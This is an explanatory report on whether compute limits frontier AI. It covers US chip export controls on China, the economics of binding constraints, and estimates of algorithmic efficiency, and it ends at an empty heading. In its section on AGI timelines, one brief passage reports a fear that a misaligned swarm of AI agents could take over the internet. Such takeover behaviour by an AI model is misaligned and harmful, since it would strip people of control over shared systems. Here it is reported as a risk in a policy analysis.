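# Whether compute is still what limits frontier AI when AGI is expected soon

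## Compute, chip denial and the argument about AGI

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions rest on the idea that the country with the most compute will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and will benefit most from it afterwards. AGI is roughly an AI as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the chip controls as a means of reaching AGI first and benefiting most from it. Harithas writes that strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will begin a hundred-year dynasty.

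Denying a rival chips may not hold it back by much if better methods can replace them. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The effect of chip denial therefore depends on whether compute still limits the most advanced ("frontier") AI, and for which purposes.

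### What the compute is for

AI chips, also known as graphics processing units or GPUs, do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Each calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 6,000 years on one chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP a second. It would take about three months on 25,000 of these chips, if they can pass intermediate results to one another fast enough. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as that of the chips themselves, and the first American rule set a threshold for each.

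Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, many of them in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer, and successful attempts make it more likely to respond in similar ways. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the push to scale up this second stage began in 2024, when labs started using it to make models reason step by step before answering. Inference is running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the lab itself.

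Models improve smoothly with more training compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Amodei gives an example with round numbers, in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a better method halves the compute needed for any given result, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei thinks every frontier company regularly makes such gains in algorithmic efficiency, most of them small.

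A lab spends its compute on three things:

- the final training run, which produces the model it releases;
- experiments, meaning trials of new data, designs and training methods, including the ones that fail;
- inference, where compute sets how many instances (running copies) of a model can work at once, and how long each can spend on a problem.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave much the same list of reasons why chips matter: training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems. Public debate tends to conflate these three uses, and the headline cost of a model usually covers only the final training run. Amodei points out that DeepSeek and the American companies own many more chips than their headline models needed, and use the rest for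 research.

### What people mean by AGI, and when they expect it

AGI has no agreed definition. Amodei defines it as AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, prefers the term "transformative AI" and the image of a country of geniuses in a data center. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, sets the bar far lower. When a conference host asked in September 2026 whether the AGI moment had come, Huang said he thought it had. He explained that a self-driving car doesn't have to make an omelette and is already superhuman in the narrow field of driving (龙, *黄仁勋发声*, in Chinese). People who define AGI this differently can both say that it is here or nearly here and still disagree about almost everything that follows. The case for chip denial depends on the broad sense used by Amodei and Anthropic.

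Forecasts put AGI, in the broad sense, only a few years away. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in 2027. Anthropic's May 2026 paper expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group dated 2 December 2026, is more cautious, describing "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement, as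 out of reach for now but possibly close.

### Four years of chip controls

American controls on chipmaking machinery for China began in 2019, according to CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank. Controls on the AI chips themselves began on 7 October 2022, with a rule restricting chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for total processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that complied.

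Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 chip that was legal to sell to China, without a new design. Its chips already had electrical fuses for working around manufacturing defects, and blowing some of them slowed the A100's links to other chips without reducing its processing power. The H800, a cut-down version of the newer H100, took a little more engineering. Both were so close to the originals that Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle the originals. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration had understood the problem by December 2022. The administration closed the gap in October 2023.

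Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which was less efficient for training than its top chips but well suited to inference. A single export rule can therefore affect the three uses of compute quite differently. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier model V3, which it reported training on H800s. Days later, Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion in one day, and people who had never thought about export controls were giving opinions on whether they worked.

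Policy has changed repeatedly since then. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December approved sales of the H200, a chip far more powerful than any China can make in quantity. The Commerce Department attached fairly strict licensing terms, and by April 2026 no H200s had reached China. Feith suspected that this was due as much to Beijing's reluctance to buy as to Washington's discipline.

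Two gaps remained. The first arose when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. The Biden administration had issued the rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, that January. Feith told the Senate that the lapse had apparently let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia chips that the US government meant to keep from China altogether. The Commerce Department issued guidance against such sales on 31 May 2026. The second gap was remote access, because export law dealt with chips that cross a border and a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia without moving any.

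The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted remote access to GPUs with an interim final rule in November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, which score a little under 16,000 each. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the Diffusion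 Rule.

It arrived during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, who had ties to a Megaspeed executive, stepped down from Nvidia on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026).

### The argument, premise by premise

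Advocates of chip denial seldom lay their reasoning out in steps. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. AGI is near.
2. Compute limits who reaches AGI, and what they gain from it.
3. Export controls can cut the rival's compute in time.
4. The resulting lead matters.

If all four hold, denying China chips now matters a great deal. Amodei's essay of January 2025 makes the whole argument. He argues that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Well-enforced controls could keep China from getting those millions, because a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. The lead would matter because AI can eventually help make better AI, so a temporary advantage might become a lasting one. Amodei presents this last step only as a possibility, and leaves open whether a world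 in which only the United States and its allies have such models would last.

The second premise combines a claim about reaching AGI with a claim about benefiting from it, and one could be true without the other. A state might have enough chips to train a model but too few to run it at scale, in which case it would reach AGI but gain little. The claim about reaching AGI also leaves unclear whose compute matters. Harithas argues that national totals are misleading because China needs only one lab with enough chips in one place. By that measure, China could keep pace with the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and probably with the next few increases in size. Harithas expected concentrating chips in one lab to stop working once a single model required millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

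The third premise depends on the first. Chip controls delay China, but the longer AGI takes, the more time China has to build its own chip industry.

As for the fourth, Anthropic estimates in its paper that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the remaining loopholes and stops Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It adds that a state can field a new military capability within weeks of having the model. Safety is a second reason for wanting a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal limits on the speed of AI development and still backs a plan that maintains export controls. Rhodium Group links the two by arguing that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

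### Three answers

The first camp, which includes Amodei, Anthropic and Feith, holds that compute is the deciding factor. Feith calls it the likely decisive factor, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Some of the best support for this view comes from Chinese sources. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

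In reply to the point about efficiency, Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the compute a lab already has. It also argues that finding them takes experiments, which need compute, so the side with more chips should pull ahead in methods too. Amodei adds that companies spend the savings from efficiency on a smarter model.

Many people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, that efficiency gets round the controls, so they dispute the second premise. In its paper on DeepSeek, CSIS found that the commentary mixed two claims. It saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, because the A800 and H800 had been legally on sale for a year. It rejected outright the claim that high-performance AI does not need huge numbers of cutting-edge American chips. Harithas is more open to that idea, arguing that today's models need so much compute because researchers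 designed them around the chips they had, and that China's shrewdest move would be to look for algorithms that need far less.

Huang gives the third answer, that AI progress is gradual and that denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance. He told the September conference that recursive self-improvement is a set of sensible engineering ideas, and that companies can test the results before they release anything. Quartz reported that in May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure" that had given Chinese companies the energy and government backing to develop faster. In 2026 he said the policy had largely backfired, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. Milton Mueller similarly argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

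Huang accepts that compute matters. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The disagreement is over the other premises, and Rhodium Group traces it to whether full recursive self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or play out gradually. If it plays out gradually, a lead of a year or two is worth less, and the growth of a Chinese chip industry sheltered by American controls is a more serious drawback. Feith disputes this drawback, arguing that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls.

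## What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

Economists call a limit binding if relaxing it would raise output with everything else unchanged. A bakery with three ovens and one overworked baker may get no more bread from a fourth oven. In that case, ovens aren't its binding constraint, even though it couldn't bake without them. An input's shadow price is the extra output from one more unit of it. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best achievable result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. The shadow price is zero when a limit doesn't bind, according to *The Shadow Value*, a chapter of an economics textbook.

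Several limits can bind at once, so it matters which one binds most. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use the term "most binding constraint" for the one whose removal would yield the most growth. Identifying it requires looking at more than one input, because the answer depends on how scarce the others are.

In AI, "output" could mean the capability of the best model, the pace of research or the amount of work that running models get done. The shadow price of compute can differ for each. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, come close to estimating it for the pace of research. They propose that AI companies cap the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI improving AI) by a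 year. In their illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, the capped share starts at 64%, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters. Their estimate relates research time lost to compute removed, as a shadow price would, but a shadow price strictly applies to a small change and this one is very large.

### Four claims about compute

People who say that compute limits AI can mean any of four things:

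- Compute is necessary for training and running frontier models.
- More compute would help the leader now.
- Lack of compute holds back the follower.
- The compute gap decides how far apart the two are.

Necessity is the weakest of these. It is just as true of electricity and competent engineers.

A leader with a warehouse full of chips that it has no power to run still needs compute, but more chips wouldn't help it. A follower that was short of chips would gain from every one it got. The positions can also be reversed. If the leader has excellent methods and every chip in use, while the follower has idle chips because nobody there knows how to train a very large model, more compute would help only the leader.

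More chips might help both labs even if the compute gap between them doesn't explain which one is ahead. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the best American and Chinese models aren't always the ones with the most training compute. Its example is xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which were probably inefficient for their size. Conversely, if returns to compute flattened out at a level that the leader had passed and the follower hadn't reached, the gap could decide the ranking even though the leader had nothing to gain from more chips.

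The case for denying China chips depends mainly on the claim about the follower, that a lack of compute is holding China back. If it isn't, losing chips would do China little harm. The case that denial would give America a lasting lead also depends on the claim about the gap, because China could advance more slowly than it otherwise would and still stay close behind by copying. Evidence that American labs are desperate for chips is about the leader and doesn't establish either claim.

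An efficiency gain narrows the compute gap between labs only if it helps the side with fewer chips more than the other side. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI notes that a method that helps both sides equally leaves that ratio unchanged. On admittedly limited evidence, Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

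### Labour and compute in research

How much a lab gains from extra compute depends on how well other inputs can stand in for it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research. Its inputs are labour, L, meaning the thinking that goes into choosing and designing experiments, and compute, K, which runs them. Research effort F is then

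F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight on compute, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call this the constant-elasticity form because σ is the same at every level of output. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where it would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

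When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and clever experimental design can largely replace brute-force trials. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and beyond some point more ideas are of little use without more experiments to test them.

With equal weights and one unit each of labour and compute, output is 1. If labour then rises tenfold, perhaps because AI systems have started doing research, and compute stays fixed, output under Cobb-Douglas rises to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour could not raise output above 1/0.5 = 2, because only the second term shrinks as labour grows.

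| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The tenfold rise in labour also increases the percentage gain from extra compute if σ is 0.5. Doubling the chips raises output by 33% before the rise in labour and by 83% after it. Under Cobb-Douglas, the doubling adds 41% in both cases. If labour and compute are complements, then, abundant AI researchers make chips more valuable, and compute can go from one constraint among several to the main one.

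Small changes in σ change the ceiling a lot. With the same equal weights, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it at about 6 when σ is roughly 0.7, and about 32 when σ is roughly 0.83. The ceiling also depends on how much extra compute would raise research output today. If σ is 0.5 and 1% more compute would raise output by only 0.2%, the ceiling is 5 instead of 2. Nobody has reliably estimated σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu got an estimate well above 1 from one version of their model and about zero from another.

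The formula is also a simplification. It measures research effort, but progress rises by less than effort if parallel teams duplicate each other's work or if good ideas get harder to find. It also treats labour only as a quantity, so enough beginners equal one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. In this model, the slower of the two sets the long-run pace of progress.

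"Compute" means different things in the two models. Tadepalli means the inference compute that runs AI researchers. For Whitfill and Wu, K is the compute that runs experiments, and chips running AI researchers add to L. Someone who says research is short of compute could mean either. A lab can move many of its chips between the two uses, and it should do so until one more chip would be worth about as much in either. This is harder with chips like the H20, which suit inference much better than training.

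### Three thought experiments

If a lab's chips doubled overnight and it had the power for them, it could run about twice as many instances of its model by morning, or let each instance spend longer on a problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. Research effort would less than double unless compute was the only thing holding it back. A better model would take months because it would need a new training run.

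Whitfill and Wu consider the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the final training run. In that case, a lab that doubles both its compute for experiments and the size of its final run can do only the same number of these experiments as before. If a rival doubles its chips at the same time, both labs gain, but the ratio of their compute stays the same.

One way to test whether compute or knowledge limits a lab is to imagine giving it a rival's code, training recipes and record of what failed, but no new chips. If the lab then catches up, it lacked knowledge. Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would catch up. Even if the lab understood everything at once, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and its rival would keep improving.

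Some of this already happens without a gift. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

Suppose the rival has ten times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective advantage is thirtyfold, and the gift of those methods cuts that to tenfold. The cut would be smaller if some of the methods help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model at each step. The design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

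MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab that already knew what those experiments would show could skip many of them and free up compute, so part of the apparent chip shortage comes from a lack of knowledge.

**A state steals a finished model's weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The thief doesn't need the compute for that training run, so the shadow price of training compute drops to zero for that model. Inference compute can still be a constraint. With a tenth of the victim's inference compute, the thief could run roughly a tenth as many instances, or the same number with a tenth of the compute each. The compute gap would still affect how much work each side got from the model, but it would no longer determine which side had the better one.

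The thief also has only that one model. It needs chips to run the experiments and training for a successor, unless it can steal that model as well.

### What else might be the binding constraint

When an input is scarce, its price tends to be high and people work to get around the shortage. Compute for Chinese labs fits this pattern well. They have trained on cut-down chips and rented advanced ones abroad, and DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about the chip bans. This supports the claim about the follower, but it doesn't show that compute is the most binding constraint.

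Two other possible constraints, electricity and memory chips, are inputs to compute, so a shortage of either contributes to a shortage of compute. Data, skilled researchers and the time experiments take are more independent of compute, and could in principle hold back a lab that had all the working chips it wanted.

The energy system's slower timetable is beginning to constrain AI development, according to International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026). Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists other obstacles to construction, including permit delays and shortages of equipment and labour. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, also reports a lack of skilled construction workers. These problems have not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*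 shows that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

If a finished data center is waiting for power, more chips don't help its owner until the power arrives. A lab with spare power and too few chips needs more chips. A shortage of electricity in the United States is therefore poor evidence about what limits AI in China.

AI chips need very fast memory next to the processor, and joining the two, a step called advanced packaging, is a separate bottleneck. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes growing shortages of both memory and packaging, which affect access to GPUs and cloud prices. Memory may matter even more for Chinese chipmakers. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described Huawei's Ascend AI chips as wholly dependent on high-bandwidth memory from Korea. The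 United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024, but press reports had given Huawei six months' warning, and so time to stockpile.

So far the leading American labs have been able to get around limits on the total supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. As their share rises, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world produces compute. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up production from there would take dramatic economic changes. Demand for running models also appears to be growing much faster than capacity. Compute could therefore constrain these labs more in a few years than it does now.

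**Data** is hard to separate from compute as a candidate, because labs can turn compute into data. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses inference compute to produce its own training material. Larsen and Dean count generating and filtering data as part of a company's compute for improving capabilities. Labs can also take data from a stronger model. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. This suggests that a lab short of data can often get more by using compute, though it doesn't prove that good data is plentiful.

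Pay is the most direct evidence of how scarce skilled researchers are. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI puts the American salaries at about double even after adjusting for the cost of living. Top researchers earn far more. Skilled people are clearly scarce, but the leading labs probably have the best of them as well as the most chips, so talent is more likely to widen China's disadvantage than to offset it. The pay gap might even be partly a result of the compute gap. If labour and compute are complements, a researcher with few chips is worth less to an employer.

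Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to finish. In a short blog post, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that AI tools let engineers prepare tests in hours instead of days, but the tests still need cluster time, power and clean data. Some of that delay is due to a shortage of compute, because more chips would shorten the queue. More chips help less with a long training run, in which each step builds on the one before.

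O'Shei cites an evaluation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It found that progress in capabilities had doubled over the year to October 2026, while staff informally reported that their productivity had risen twelvefold. In the worked example, twelve times the labour would multiply output by about 1.8 if σ were 0.5 and by about 3.5 under Cobb-Douglas. The doubling is closer to the first figure, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and slow checking of results could produce the same pattern without a shortage of chips.

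## How fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute a model needs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. To measure improvements in it, researchers work out how much compute an older training recipe would have needed to match a new model, then divide by the compute used to train the new model. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It extends the curve of performance against compute for the 2025 recipe and finds that this recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

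A recipe includes the training data as well as the model's design and the training method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. An AI company can compare recipes using its own records. Outsiders have to rely on public models and methods, and their estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from about 2 times a year to 60.

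### Estimates of the yearly gain

For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute needed for a model halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. This estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 230 language models using data that ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and got about six times a year. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to tell good models apart, so they combined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model gets a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about 50% on it. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

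C = k ln F + b

k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln F, where F is compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe but differ in how much compute they took. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement with its old recipe, a lab would have to raise ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying its compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

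The estimate depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 gives 4 times a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They got about 9 times a year when they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones. They had too little data to test whether a better recipe saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, so they assumed that it does.

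Their figures also suggest that the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and that better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 points of that with no increase in training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher estimate, that perhaps 60–80% of progress comes from something other than more training compute and more spending on data.

A much larger estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after pretraining, and tracks the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. This is closer to the situation of a lab catching up than to the leader's. Distillation can inflate any measure of this kind, because a small model that learned from a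 large one appears to need very little compute if the large model's compute isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for that reason.

### Gains that grow with scale

Statistical estimates give a rate of progress but don't show which improvements produced it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that replaced innovations in a small modern language model with their older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. For most innovations, the increase was less than twofold. The researchers also tested all the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

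That is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the older statistical estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by changing the size of the training runs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that it saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Its prediction error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases, so the gap between them keeps widening. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of current transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while compute budgets grow 4.1-fold, so it slightly more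 than doubles for every tenfold increase in compute.

Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting mistaken advice about how to spend compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models rather than more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice did little harm in small training runs but more in large ones.

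For a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the estimated gains were 352 times from transformers, 3.7 times from the corrected proportions and 2.6 times from all the changes that work equally well at any scale. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

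This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (learned weights), and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve changes the total a lot. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML lists a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. The scale-dependent share is close to 90% in both versions, so it seems more reliable than the total. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

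If the finding is right, labs with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than labs with large ones. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20 times over a decade, less than the 32 times Moore's law would give for hardware. A method whose benefit grows with scale also increases a leader's effective advantage over a follower that trains smaller models.

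The yearly rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which older model is used for comparison, because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. Mixture of experts roughly doubles a transformer's efficiency, and Gundlach and colleagues treat that doubling as constant at every scale. If labs used it in ever larger runs and discovered nothing else, their efficiency would still rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer it would double once and then stay the same. Some of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be old discoveries saving more compute as training runs grow.

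Davidson suggests that companies correct for this by running the new recipe with the old compute budget. In the example, the 2026 recipe with 10^25 FLOP does as well as the 2025 recipe would with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. The correction is modest because the company compares itself with last year's recipe rather than one from 2012. These numbers are invented, and Davidson wants companies to publish real ones, partly because they bear on whether AI could keep improving itself without more chips.

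### Data and model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues had not. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on combinations of model recipes and public datasets representing 2019 to 2025. Because the training text varied, they couldn't fairly compare how well the models predicted text, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

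At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by 3.7. The 2019 dataset consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a combined gain of about 44 times in six years. The compute needed for a given result therefore fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year (the sixth root of 44).

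| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining with public methods and data, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
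| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The difference between 1.9 and 6 compounds every year. Six years at sixfold a year would be a gain of more than 46,000-fold, about a thousand times what Patel and Han measured.

Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pretraining. The benchmark scores that Ho and colleagues used include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though it made the models much more expensive to run. Multiplying their 44-fold gain by 10 gives a 440-fold gain over six years, or about 2.8-fold a year. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that reasoning explains less than half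 of the gap between their estimate and sixfold a year.

The size of a training run probably matters too. An innovation that helps mainly in large runs would hardly show up in a run of 10^19 FLOP, which is a ten-millionth the size of a run of 10^26. Patel and Han add that much of the work on model design was meant to make larger runs possible, not to save compute at a fixed size, because training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about the engineering that keeps chips busy as clusters get bigger. If that engineering only keeps the same share of the chips' capacity in use, the usual measure shows no gain in efficiency, even though the company couldn't have trained the bigger model without it.

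Frontier labs also have private methods and data that experiments with public recipes can't include. Sixfold is only the middle of a range that starts at 1, so the two results don't formally contradict each other.

The 12-fold gain from data may not carry over to frontier models. A small model needs carefully chosen data because it has little capacity, while a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han point out that very strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the published literature that data contributed at most about a 3-fold gain, and called that estimate highly uncertain.

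*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued for the importance of data a year before this experiment, but it also said that changes in model design and training methods were starting to matter more. It attributed even the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because there was little success to reinforce until pretrained models became good enough to solve some problems by themselves.

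### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

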